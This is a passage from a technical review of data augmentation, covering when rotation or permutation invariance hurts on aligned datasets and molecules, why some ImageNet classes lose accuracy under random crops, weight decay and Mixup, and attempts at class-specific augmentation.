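They assign an orientation to each input using a small equivariant network with random, untrained weights, whose output turns with the input. They then train another small network to predict the label from this orientation alone, and repeat the procedure after rotating every input at random, which destroys any information in the orientation. The measure is the error with random rotations divided by the error without them. For classification, it is the accuracy without random rotations divided by the accuracy with them. A value of 1 means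 that the orientation does not help predict the label.

| Task | Measure |
|---|---|
| QM7b dipole, molecules deliberately aligned by their dipoles | 3.54 |
| ModelNet40, object category | 1.41 |
| QM9, three properties | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| QM7b dipole, original orientations | 1.03 |

The first row is a check with a known answer. A molecule's dipole moment is an arrow describing how unevenly its charge is distributed. Lawrence and colleagues rotated each QM7b molecule so that the arrow pointed along the same axis, making the direction to predict the same for every molecule. The measure rose to 3.54. On ModelNet40, orientation alone was enough to classify 12.5% of the objects correctly, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On the Swiss roll, where the first test failed, the second measure rose as the spirals separated.

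The second measure worked poorly on MNIST, where an orientation can take only four values and the label can take ten. It also depends on the untrained network that assigns the orientations, although changing that network's size made little difference on QM9. Lawrence and colleagues have not found a threshold above which augmentation is likely to hurt.

### Regression with few features and with many

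For linear regression, we can calculate when the harm occurs. Lawrence and colleagues analyse a version with n training examples and d features, where each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ². The transformations leave d₀ of the d directions unchanged, and the true rule uses only those. The inputs are Gaussian, but the transformations may change their distribution, so invariant and non-invariant directions may be correlated. Augmenting with the whole group amounts to fitting the d₀ invariant directions and ignoring the rest. The risk is the average squared error on new, untransformed inputs, excluding label noise.

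When there are fewer features than examples (d < n − 1) and the fit has no weight penalty, the risks are

- without augmentation: σ²d / (n − d − 1),
- with augmentation: σ²d₀ / (n − d₀ − 1).

With n = 100, d = 50 and d₀ = 10, the risk is 50/49 σ² ≈ 1.02σ² without augmentation and 10/89 σ² ≈ 0.11σ² with it, about nine times smaller. Neither formula depends on the correlations between features, so augmentation always helps in this setting. There is enough data to estimate every weight without bias, and the 40 unnecessary weights only fit noise. In the earlier example where x₂ was a copy of x₁, augmentation hurt because of the weight penalty.

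Averaging an ordinary model's predictions over the transformations at test time is less safe. Suppose two features each have variance 1, their correlation is r, and the group flips the sign of the second. By the formula in the paper, the averaged model's risk is σ²/(n − 3) × 1/(1 − r²) and the ordinary model's is 2σ²/(n − 3), so averaging is worse whenever r² is above ½. At r = 0.9, the averaged model's risk is 2.6 times the ordinary model's, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

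This happens because it is hard to tell how much weight each of two nearly identical features should get. If the true weights are 1 and 0, a fit might return 1.5 and −0.5, which gives almost the same predictions on the original data. Averaging over the flip cancels the second term and leaves 1.5x₁, which is 50% too large. This is consistent with the theorem by Lyle and colleagues that averaging never raises the augmented loss, because the risk here is measured on untransformed data.

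When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the standard method finds the one with the smallest norm. This acts like a weight penalty even if the programmer didn't set one. Lawrence and colleagues show that augmentation can hurt in this setting in two ways.

The first has nothing to do with alignment. Suppose the data are perfectly symmetric, all features are independent with variance 1, and the true weights have length 1. For large n, the risk with augmentation is

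(1 − n/d₀) + σ² / (d₀/n − 1), for d₀ > n.

The second term grows sharply as the number of invariant features approaches the number of examples, because the model has barely enough features to fit the noisy labels exactly and needs very large weights to do it. With n = 100 and σ² = 0.25, the risk is about 0.75 for d₀ = 200 but 2.59 for d₀ = 110. Without augmentation, the same formula applies with d in place of d₀, and 500 features give a risk of 0.86. So augmentation can help or hurt, depending on how many features it leaves.

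Augmentation can also hurt when invariant and non-invariant directions are correlated. Lawrence and colleagues consider data with a few strong patterns, each an equal mixture of one invariant and one non-invariant direction, and very weak variation in all other directions. If there are fewer strong patterns than examples, training finds the true rule on average with or without augmentation, but augmentation makes it more sensitive to noise. For n = 100, d = 500, d₀ = 200 and 50 strong patterns, their formulas give a risk of 1.25σ² without augmentation and 2σ² with it.

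The difference comes from the number of weak directions, those that barely vary in new data. A model that fits every training label exactly also fits the noise, and the noise does less harm when it is spread over many weak directions. The ordinary model has 450 of them, and augmentation leaves only 150. Lawrence and colleagues simulated these sizes 200 times, and augmentation did worse when the correlations were strong, as the theory predicts.

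Modern networks usually have more parameters than examples, so the second setting resembles them more closely, although a network learns its own features and this regression doesn't.

### Shapes and molecules

ModelNet40 contains 12,311 computer-aided designs of objects in 40 categories. Most researchers use a version in which all the objects are aligned. Lawrence and colleagues trained two networks on it, Graphormer and a larger standard transformer, with and without random rotations, and tested them on both aligned and randomly rotated objects. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

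| Network | Trained on | Aligned test objects | Rotated test objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | original data | 78.1 | 16.9 |
| Graphormer | rotated data | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| Transformer | original data | 84.5 | 7.9 |
| Transformer | rotated data | 76.8 | 75.7 |

Rotating an object never changes its category, but augmentation lowered accuracy on the aligned test objects by 16 percentage points in Graphormer and 8 in the transformer. Graphormer had 0.8 million parameters and the transformer 4.7 million, so limited capacity may explain part of Graphormer's larger drop, although the two networks differ in other ways. The unaugmented networks, however, are nearly useless for classifying objects in arbitrary orientations.

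Building the symmetry into the network didn't avoid the drop in performance. An equivariant network scored 60.1% on the aligned objects, and a version of Graphormer that averaged its outputs over random rotations scored 61.9%. Lawrence and colleagues prove that this kind of network can't use orientation. If the loss function is also unaffected by rotation, gradient descent takes the same steps however each training example is rotated, so the final weights are the same for aligned and unaligned data.

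Augmentation mostly helped or made no difference on the molecular datasets, even on test molecules in their original orientations, although these datasets are just as strongly aligned as the data where it hurt. The table gives the average error of Graphormer and a small equivariant network with a similar number of parameters on seven of the properties they predicted. The two dipole rows differ because the target in QM7b is the whole dipole vector, which the program rotates along with the molecule, while the target in QM9 is only the vector's length.

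| Property | No augmentation | Random rotations in training | Built-in equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM7b dipole vector (atomic units) | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| QM7b average polarizability (atomic units) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| QM9 dipole length (debye) | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.131 |
| QM9 highest occupied orbital (eV) | 0.108 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| QM9 orbital energy gap (eV) | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.151 |
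| QM9 heat capacity (cal/mol K) | 0.143 | 0.147 | 0.110 |
| QM9 zero-point energy (eV) | 0.0110 | 0.0121 | 0.0091 |

Of the twelve QM9 properties, only the zero-point energy (the vibrational energy that a molecule keeps even at absolute zero) got worse by more than the variation between three repeated runs. The dipole length and the three properties related to orbital energies improved. Four total-energy properties had errors of 5 to 7 eV that varied widely between runs, so they are weak evidence either way.

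The second measure fits this pattern better than the first. By the first measure, all three datasets are strongly aligned, but orientation predicts the label noticeably only in ModelNet40. Within ModelNet40, Lawrence and colleagues also found no trend linking how strongly a category is aligned to the change in its accuracy from augmentation.

The results on the deliberately aligned QM7b molecules support the same explanation. When the dipoles all pointed the same way, the unaugmented network's error fell from 0.100 to 0.037. This was slightly lower than the equivariant network's 0.041, which alignment can't change. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, but the equivariant network had a much lower error on the original data.

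### Why rotation still helps aligned molecules

If the molecules in the training and test sets already share an orientation, it isn't obvious what a network gains from rotated copies. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from small parts of the molecule. A carbon atom with three hydrogens attached may point up in one molecule and sideways in another, even if the molecules are aligned as wholes. Rotating whole molecules also rotates their parts, so the network can learn to recognise this group in any orientation and reuse what it has learned about it.

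To test whether the parts are less aligned, they chose three atoms at random from each QM9 molecule and cut out each atom with its bonded neighbours, which gave 392,000 fragments. A classifier distinguished original fragments from rotated ones with only 65.9% accuracy, against 98.3% for whole molecules. They also trained a network to predict the random rotation applied to an input. Its average error was 13.5 degrees on whole molecules and 53.7 degrees on fragments.

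However, parts are also less aligned than whole objects in ModelNet40, where augmentation hurt. The classifier's accuracy was 55.6% for a patch of 10 neighbouring points, 81.5% for 100 points and 96.6% for all 1,024. So the hypothesis can explain why rotation is useful for aligned molecules, but it can't explain the difference between the datasets without the second measure. Molecules may also reuse their parts more than furniture does. Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link.

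### Crystals written as text

Permutations can cause the same problem as rotations. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Generate Stable Inorganic Materials as Text*, Gruver, Sriram and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2 language models to generate new crystals. They described each crystal by the lengths and angles of its repeating cell, followed by a list of the atoms in the cell and their positions. The order of the list makes no physical difference, so shuffling it looks like a safe augmentation.

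In early experiments with the smallest model (7 billion parameters), shuffling the order of the atoms made the generated crystals slightly worse. The share in which no atoms overlapped fell from 92.5% to 89.2%, and the share with no net electric charge fell from 82.9% to 81.7%. Gruver and colleagues therefore left the order alone, explaining that it often carried useful information, such as which elements belong together. They still applied random shifts to the atoms' positions, which also leave a crystal unchanged.

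Lawrence and colleagues confirmed that the order follows a convention. They trained a classifier on top of a small pretrained language model to tell shuffled descriptions from original ones, and the classifier was right 95% of the time.

Order matters more for this task than for classification because a language model writes the list one atom at a time. If the lists follow a convention, the atoms so far are a good guide to the next one, but if the program shuffles every list, any remaining atom could be next. A cell with four different atoms has 24 equally likely orders, so even a perfect model can give each one a probability of at most 1/24. The model has to learn every order, although one would be enough to generate the crystal.

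Dobberstein and Hamaekers (2025) give related evidence in *Materium*. They trained a 43-million-parameter transformer from scratch on about 600,000 materials with each of four rules for ordering the atoms. They generated 1,024 crystals with each version, then used a simulation to move the atoms to a nearby low-energy arrangement. "Energy above hull" is a standard measure of instability, so lower is better.

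| Order of atoms | Average energy above hull (eV per atom) | Stable, unique and new (%) | Typical movement of atoms (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest element first | 0.098 | 20.9 | 0.208 |
| Heaviest element first | 0.097 | 22.7 | 0.208 |
| By position | 0.082 | 22.0 | 0.142 |
| Random | 0.164 | 18.7 | 0.448 |

Random order did worst on every measure, with twice the instability of sorting by position. But to save time, Dobberstein and Hamaekers gave each material one random order and kept it throughout training, so the model had neither a consistent ordering rule nor the variety of fresh shuffles. Their experiment therefore measures the value of a consistent ordering rule. Only the smaller comparison by Gruver and colleagues tests shuffling as augmentation.

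## Which image classes lose accuracy under uniform augmentation, and why?

Uniform augmentation usually raises average accuracy on photographs, but the average hides losses in a minority of classes. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, each with at most 1,300 training images and 50 validation images. The evidence mainly concerns random resized crop, the most widely used strong augmentation.

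Random resized crop cuts a random rectangle out of a photograph and enlarges it to the network's input size. It picks the share of the picture to keep uniformly at random between a minimum set by the programmer, usually 8%, and 100%. At 8%, a crop from a 500 by 375 pixel photograph is about 122 pixels square. A minimum of 100% keeps essentially the whole picture every time.

### The average rises and "academic gown" falls

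Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with the minimum crop area set at various levels from 100% down to 8% of the image, and averaged results over 20 networks per setting. As the crops got smaller, average test accuracy rose, but accuracy fell steadily from 62% to 40% on the class "academic gown" and from 68% to 46% on "barn spider". A developer who chose the crop size by average accuracy would pick one of the strongest settings without noticing these losses.

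Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, repeated the experiment with ten networks per setting. The table gives the accuracy in percent. The 50 classes that lost the most accuracy were most accurate with a minimum of 60%.

| Smallest crop | All 1,000 classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
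| 60% | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| 8% | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |

Going from 60% to 8% lowered accuracy on the 50 classes by an average of 5.2 points and raised it on the others by an average of 2.5 points. There are 19 times as many of the others, so the overall average rose by 2.1 points.

The damage can carry over to other tasks. Developers often take a network trained on ImageNet, freeze it, and train only a new final layer for their own classes. Balestriero and colleagues did this with a 10,000-class version of the species collection iNaturalist, and strong crops during the ImageNet training reduced accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. A final layer can only combine features the frozen network already computes, so it cannot restore a distinction the network never learned. Because this is one class out of 10,000, it shows how large such a loss can be but not how common such losses are.

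Balestriero and colleagues counted the affected ImageNet classes by comparing networks trained with and without the augmentation. For each class, they tested the hypothesis that augmentation had raised its accuracy. The table gives the percentage of classes that failed the test at two levels of confidence. They ran the same test for weight decay.

| Network | Method tested | Classes that failed, 95% confidence | Classes that failed, 99% confidence |
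|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random crops | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| ViT-small | random crops | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | random crops | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | weight decay | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | weight decay | 17.1 | 3.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | weight decay | 78.8 | 63.9 |

At 99% confidence, up to 1% of classes could fail by chance. The 2.6% for ResNet-50 is clearly above that, but the 0.7% for ViT (a vision transformer) is not.

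The newer networks can still lose accuracy on some classes. The test compares strong crops with no crops, so it doesn't detect a loss when a class does better with strong crops than with none but worse than with mild ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared each class's accuracy under the strongest crops with its best accuracy at any crop setting. By that measure, a vision transformer of the same size lost accuracy on much the same classes as ResNet-50.

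### Weight decay does it too

Weight decay penalises large weights regardless of what the images show, so it teaches no invariance. Yet it lowered accuracy on far more classes than cropping did. Balestriero and colleagues also found that increasing weight decay raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others, and dropout gave the same pattern. Wrong invariances therefore cannot be the only reason some classes lose accuracy.

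Their explanation for all three methods is that each class has its own best amount of regularisation, so a single setting tuned to the average suits the majority.

However, the counts in the table don't show that weight decay is less fair than cropping. Cropping raises average accuracy a good deal, which helps most classes pass the test. Weight decay probably didn't raise ConvNeXt's average at all, since 79% of its classes fail. If so, the failures are due more to a poorly chosen setting than to an unequal effect.

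Language models provide similar evidence. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so each token in its vocabulary acts as a class, and most of these classes are rare. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews. In one set of runs, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0 to 1 increased the average training loss by a third, from 0.051 to 0.068. When every token in the vocabulary counted equally, the loss rose to about two and a half times its starting value, from 0.066 to 0.163. The loss therefore increased mostly on rare tokens. These training losses show that the models fitted rare tokens less well, but they don't measure predictions on new text. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, so rarity can explain only a small part of the accuracy losses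 there.

### Better labels remove much of the loss

A class's accuracy depends on the labels of its 50 validation images, and each ImageNet image has only one label, even if it shows several things. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) gives the example of a picture of an ox, a barn and a fence that is labeled only "ox", so a prediction of "barn" counts as an error. Missing labels of this kind account for up to 60% of networks' errors on ImageNet.

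Some ImageNet classes are also impossible to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced new labels, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"), that allow several correct answers for each validation image.

Kirichenko and colleagues scored their networks with both the original labels and ReaL. They defined a class's loss as its best accuracy at any crop setting minus its accuracy with the strongest crops. With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points, compared with 37 under ReaL. The 50 classes that lost most under the original labels lost 5 points on average with those labels and 1 point with ReaL. No class lost more than 11 points under ReaL.

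In a class of 50 images, 4 percentage points of accuracy is two images. The measured accuracy loss is also slightly too large, because it is defined using the best of ten noisy measurements, which tends to be higher than the true value. This bias affects both sets of labels, so the fall from 83 to 37 is more reliable than either number alone.

"Barn spider", one of the most dramatic examples in the first study, no longer loses accuracy under strong cropping after the rescoring. In the networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained, accuracy on the original labels for this class fell from 63% with a minimum crop of 70% to 47% with a minimum of 8%, close to the fall from 68% to 46% that Balestriero and colleagues had reported. With ReaL labels, the strongest crops gave the highest accuracy of any setting, so many of the answers counted as mistakes matched another acceptable label.

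ImageNet's animal labels are known to be unreliable. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts to check the 13,450 validation images in its 269 wild animal classes, and 12.3% of the images had the wrong label. The share was 7% for birds, 27% for reptiles, and 98% for the class "black-footed ferret", where nearly all the pictures showed domestic ferrets. Only 15% of the land invertebrate classes, which include spiders, refer to a single species. An accuracy change of a few points in one of these classes is therefore hard to interpret, even under ReaL.

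According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), ReaL's makers kept an original label without further checking when six neural networks all agreed with it, so any labeling error the six shared would remain in ReaL.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set again in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that a third of the images show objects from more than one class, and that 3.8% show nothing from any ImageNet class. They also argue that earlier corrections, including ReaL, kept a flawed list of classes. Rescoring the crop experiments with the new labels could raise or lower the count of 37 classes.

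Allowing several answers also makes the test more lenient. Suppose a picture labelled "academic gown" shows a graduate in a gown and a mortarboard. A network trained with mild crops answers "academic gown", and one trained with strong crops answers "mortarboard". ReaL marks both answers correct, so the measured accuracy for gowns doesn't fall, even though the second network may have become worse at recognising them. Volkov and colleagues offer a stricter test that also uses corrected labels. They drew a box around each object and score networks on cut-outs that contain exactly one object.

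### When crops of one class look like another class

Some classes still lose accuracy under ReaL. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to overlap between classes. A small crop of a car photo may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to predict "car" for wheels, and its accuracy on the separate class "wheel" falls.

The effect depends on how often each class produces crops that look alike. Suppose a dataset has equally many photographs of cars and wheels, and 10% of the crops from the "wheel" photographs show a wheel with a bit of bodywork around it. With mild cropping, 2% of the crops from the "car" photographs look like this too. Then 2 in 12 of these crops have the label "car", so the network's best answer is "wheel". If stronger cropping raises the 2% to 15% and the crops from the "wheel" photographs don't change, 15 in 25 have the label "car". The network's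 best answer is then "car", which is wrong for the crops that come from "wheel" photographs.

The bias theorem doesn't imply that test accuracy falls, but accuracy does fall when the mislabelled copies of one class resemble genuine test images of another.

Class size also matters. If 8% of the car crops look like a wheel with bodywork, 8 in 18 of these images are labelled "car", and "wheel" is still the more common label. With half as many wheel photographs, 8 in 13 are labelled "car", which becomes the more common label. ImageNet has 104 classes with fewer than 1,300 training images, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that 21% of these were among the worst-hit classes, at least twice the share expected if the losses fell on classes at random. On average, though, accuracy on the 104 classes fell by only 0.6 points with stronger cropping.

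Balestriero and colleagues had proposed a different mechanism, in which a class loses accuracy because crops of its own images leave out the object. They tested six popular networks, already trained on ImageNet, on crops of varying size. On average, accuracy began to fall when a crop kept less than 30% of the picture. But the networks could still recognise some classes from 8%, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. The same classes were fragile in all six networks, and the results were similar for CutOut (which blanks out part of the image) and for colour changes.

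If crops can keep as little as 8% of the picture, 46% of them keep less than half. For a class that is recognisable only when at least half of the picture is visible, only about 54% of training crops would be useful, while all the crops of a more robust class could be. In effect, uniform cropping turns a balanced dataset into an unbalanced one. Balestriero and colleagues used neural networks to decide when a crop had lost its label, so their measurement depends on what those networks had learned and may not match what a person would recognise.

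The two mechanisms can operate together, but they imply different remedies. Cropping a class less should help if its own crops cause the loss, but if the cause is overlap with another class, the other class's crops need to change. Attempts to repair the damage favour the overlap explanation.

### Four kinds of confusion

To find out which classes overlap, Kirichenko and colleagues looked at the most common mistakes on the classes that lost the most accuracy. They measured how much the strongest crops raised the confusion rate for each pair of classes, which is the share of images from the first class that the network assigns to the second. They sorted the pairs into four kinds by whether the classes are similar in meaning and whether images often have both labels in ReaL.

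The table gives each kind's share of the confusions and one example. The last column is the number of validation images with both labels, as a percentage of those with at least one of the two.

| Kind of confusion | Share of confusions | Example | Rise in confusion rate (points) | Images with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: similar objects | 53% | frying pan taken for wok | 3.4 | 5% |
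| Co-occurring: different objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown taken for mortarboard | 18.4 | 50% |
| Ambiguous: practically the same class | 16% | sunglass taken for sunglasses | 13.0 | 81% |
| Unrelated | 10% | bath towel taken for pillow | 4.4 | 0% |

For ambiguous classes, the crops mostly change which of two correct answers the network prefers. As the network labeled more "sunglass" images "sunglasses", the opposite confusion, "sunglasses" images labeled "sunglass", fell by 22.4 points. Confusions between fine-grained or unrelated classes, which make up 63% of the total, are usually real mistakes because few images deserve both labels.

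This is compatible with the finding that ReaL removes most of the loss, because three of the four largest increases in the list are between ambiguous or co-occurring classes, where both answers are often correct under ReaL. Most of the genuine confusions are smaller, typically 3 to 8 points. The list also overrepresents genuine mistakes because it includes the classes that lost most under ReaL.

"Academic gown" is the clearest case of co-occurring classes. Its confusion with "mortarboard" rose by 18.4 points, which would account for most of the 22-point fall that Balestriero and colleagues measured. Kirichenko and colleagues explain that a crop of a picture labeled "academic gown" may show only the mortarboard, which would teach the network to answer "academic gown" for mortarboards. But they measured the opposite change, with the network labeling gowns as "mortarboard" more often and mortarboards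 as "academic gown" less often. The same mechanism can produce this result if the damaging crops come from pictures labeled "mortarboard" that show only the gown.

The boundaries between the four kinds are rough. Kirichenko and colleagues measured similarity in meaning partly with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree, and partly with word representations from a language-processing program. WordNet gives "coffee mug" and "cup" a similarity of only 0.19 and "muzzle" and "sandal" 0.56, but they class the first pair as ambiguous and the second as unrelated. They left animals out of this analysis because of the unreliable labels, so the shares don't cover barn spiders or any of the other 397 animal classes.

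### Other datasets and networks

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the full ImageNet experiment on the newest networks. The existing repetitions use smaller datasets, other architectures or other transformations.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that many of the same classes lost the most accuracy in EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network. RandAugment, the ready-made set of random transformations, raised a vision transformer's average accuracy by about 0.5 points at its standard strength but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on a minority of classes. Random colour changes raised ResNet-50's average by only 0.1 points, and many classes lost accuracy. With these two augmentations, the models mostly confused classes that differ in colour or texture. On Flowers102, a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, random crops raised average accuracy by 2 points but lowered it for some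 classes.

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the crop experiment on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with four runs per setting. As cropping increased, accuracy fell much sooner than on ImageNet. On FashionMNIST, accuracy on "coat" fell from 86% to almost zero once crops removed 43% of the image's height and width, leaving about a third of its area. "Sandal" reached its best accuracy, 99.4%, with 36% of the height and width removed. Trousers also remained easy to recognise in small crops.

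The images in these datasets are tiny, so a crop leaves few pixels. The cropping rule probably contributed too. In the ImageNet experiments, the program picks a new random crop size each time and often keeps most of the picture. Angelakis and Rass gave every training image the same crop size, so at strong settings the network trained only on parts of coats but was tested on whole ones.

On FashionMNIST, EfficientNetV2S behaved much like ResNet-50. A Swin transformer, which processes an image in small patches, began losing accuracy at heavier cropping. Its accuracy on "dress" started to fall rapidly when cropping removed 47% of each side, compared with 40% for ResNet-50, and its accuracy on "coat" did so at 30%, compared with 23%. However, the transformer's best average accuracy was slightly lower. Removing the left-right flip delayed the losses a little and had no other important effect.

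Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, tested whether cropping widens the gap in accuracy between the best and worst classes. They trained ResNet-50 with eight crop settings. On ImageNet, the gap was 3.0 points narrower with cropping. On four smaller datasets it was 0.5 to 1.0 points wider, about as much as their measurements varied. They conclude that some classes do much worse than others with or without augmentation.

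This doesn't contradict the losses that Balestriero and colleagues reported. Accuracy on "academic gown" fell to 40%, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments the worst tenth of ImageNet classes averaged only 36%. A class can lose many points without becoming one of the worst, and then the gap stays the same. The gap measures how unequal the classes are overall, so it can shrink while particular classes lose accuracy.

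### Blended images

Mixup blends the labels as well as the images, so the labels still match the augmented images. CutMix and PuzzleMix also mix the labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image onto another, and PuzzleMix combines the most informative parts of two images.

Some classes still lose accuracy when training images are blended. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023), in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained at least five networks with each method and compared each class's accuracy with its accuracy in networks trained without blending. WideResNet and PreActResNet in the table are variants of ResNet.

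| Dataset and network | Method | Change in average accuracy (points) | Classes that lost accuracy | Average loss in those classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Mixup | +0.86 | 332 of 1,000 | 2.19 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CutMix | +1.63 | 225 of 1,000 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-2 | Mixup | +0.84 | 32 of 100 | 3.98 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-2 | CutMix | +1.06 | 21 of 100 | 7.38 |
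| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28-2 | PuzzleMix | +2.48 | 11 of 100 | 4.67 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-50 | Mixup | +1.49 | 24 of 100 | 2.22 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-50 | CutMix | +3.02 | 13 of 100 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-50 | PuzzleMix | +4.03 | 6 of 100 | 1.73 |

These counts include every class whose average accuracy fell at all. A class that blending didn't affect would appear to lose about half the time, so Mixup harmed fewer than the 332 ImageNet classes counted. The count can't be compared with the 4.5% of classes that failed the statistical test for cropping. The average loss was 2.19 points, or about one image in 50, but some individual losses were large. With PreActResNet-50, Mixup lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100's "dolphin" class by 6.67 points and raised it on "beetle" by 7.33.

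To find out why Mixup harms some classes, Lee and colleagues blended ImageNet validation images at increasing strength and showed them to a trained ResNet. In most cases, the classes that Mixup harmed became unrecognisable sooner than the classes it helped. This resembles what Balestriero and colleagues found for crops. The mixed label assumes that half of each image carries half of the information about its class, which is more accurate for some classes than for others. PuzzleMix, which is designed to keep the informative parts of both images, lowered accuracy for the fewest classes on every network Lee and colleagues tested.

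Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Mixup on CIFAR-100 with a smaller ResNet. Average accuracy rose from 78.11% to 78.53%, and the confusions that got worse were mostly between classes in the same broad category. So the fine-grained confusions most common among ImageNet's worst-hit classes also appear with an augmentation that never crops an object out of the picture.

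## Does it help to give each class its own augmentation?

Since uniform augmentation costs some classes accuracy, an obvious remedy is to treat the classes differently. Changing the colours of a car leaves it a car, but an orange that turns yellow looks like a lemon. Class-specific augmentation replaces the single distribution of transformations Q with a separate distribution Q_y for each class y. The training loop is otherwise the same, and it minimises

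(1/n) Σ_i E [ L(f(g·x_i), y_i) ], with g drawn from Q_y for y = y_i.

For example, a digit recogniser could train on 0s and 8s rotated by any angle, but on 6s and 9s rotated by at most 45 degrees.

The gains have been smaller than this reasoning suggests. Class-specific augmentation has beaten a shared distribution in a few small experiments and lost in others. On ImageNet, removing the augmentation from the classes it had hurt lowered their accuracy further, while weakening it for the classes they get confused with recovered some of the lost accuracy.

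### Unknown labels, huge searches and giveaways

Class-specific augmentation requires each input's label, which is available during training but not at test time. This is a problem only for methods that also average predictions over transformed copies of each test input, because choosing those copies would require the label that the network is supposed to predict.

Finding good distributions is also much harder. Rommel, Moreau and colleagues (2021), in *CADDA*, count the possible augmentation policies. A policy consists of L alternatives, from which the program picks one at random for each batch, and each alternative is a chain of K operations. Each operation has a type, a strength and a probability with which the program applies it. With N_O types, N_μ strengths, N_p probabilities and |Y| classes, the number of policies is

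(N_p × N_μ × N_O)^(L × K × |Y|).

The number of classes, |Y|, is in the exponent, so the search space grows exponentially with it. For a uniform policy, |Y| is replaced by 1. In a small test on the digits 4, 6, 8 and 9, Rommel and colleagues allowed only flips and rotations without adjustable strengths, with L = 5 and K = 1. There were 16 options per operation, which gives 16⁵ ≈ 1 million uniform policies and 16²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ class-specific ones. The classifier chooses among the classes for each image, so the best augmentation for one class can depend on those for the others. Otherwise, four separate searches of a million policies each would be enough.

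Rommel and colleagues drew 20,000 uniform and 20,000 class-specific policies at random and trained a network with each. The best uniform policy was to do nothing, since none of the available transformations is harmless for all four digits. The class-specific search found that 8s can be mirrored and 9s can occasionally be rotated a quarter turn, and it produced a more accurate network. But it did better than the uniform search only after 10,000 trials, and the search took 14.4 days of computation on one graphics processor.

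A transformation used on only one class can itself reveal the label. Suppose a dataset has equally many spiders and dogs, all photographed upright, and the program rotates the spiders by random quarter turns and leaves the dogs upright. Every upside-down training picture shows a spider, so the network can lower its loss by predicting "spider" for anything upside down, including a dog. Only a quarter of the spiders stay upright, so upright dogs outnumber upright spiders four to one, and the network will lean towards "dog" when an upright picture is hard to make out. If the program applied the same random turns to both classes, orientation would carry no information about the label.

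Such a cue helps if it also holds in the images the network later classifies, and hurts otherwise. The main papers on class-specific augmentation, from the first digit experiments to the ImageNet studies, do not test for this effect.

### Deformations learned from each digit

Hauberg, Freifeld and colleagues (2016), in *Dreaming More Data*, avoided the search by taking the transformations from the data. Two handwritten 2s usually differ by a smooth distortion, so the distortions that turn one 2 into another show how 2s vary. Their transformations are diffeomorphisms, which are smooth deformations with smooth inverses, like stretching a rubber sheet without tearing or folding it. The method works on one class at a time:

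1. Take 500 images of the digit and link each one to its five nearest neighbours.
2. For each linked pair, find a smooth deformation that turns one image into the other. Fifty numbers describe each deformation, two for each of 25 points on a grid.
3. Fit a bell curve to these numbers. Its mean is zero, because each pair supplies a deformation and its reverse, which cancel. Its covariance records which deformations are common in the class.
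4. Draw a new deformation from the bell curve and apply it to a random training image of the same digit.

Each class gave about 2,940 deformations. The most common variation among 2s was whether the tail bends up or down, and among 8s it was where the strokes cross. The deformations cannot add or remove a loop, so they never turn a 2 with a looped base into a 2 without one. Choosing random training images to deform makes up for this, because the dataset contains both kinds of 2.

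Hauberg and colleagues compared this with Infinite MNIST, an elaborate hand-designed scheme of shifts, rotations, scalings and small distortions, generating a million images per class with each method. The table gives the percentage of test digits that two kinds of network got wrong.

| Training data | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Original MNIST | 1.42 | 0.65 |
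| Hand-designed transformations | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Learned deformations | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Hand-designed, from 500 images per class | 2.59 | 1.04 |
| Learned, from 500 images per class | 1.06 | 0.84 |

The learned deformations gave better results in every comparison, and the gain was largest when data was scarce. The gain was smaller for convolutional networks, and with the full dataset it was about as large as the variation between runs.

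These results don't show that the deformations have to differ between classes. The learned scheme was both more realistic than the hand-designed one and class-specific, and either property could explain its success. Hauberg and colleagues did not train a network on deformations pooled from all ten digits, which would have separated the effects of the two properties.

The method needs no labels at test time because it only generates training images. Its deformations imitate differences between real images of a class, so they are less likely to add an artificial cue than a transformation chosen from a list.

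### A range of rotations for each class

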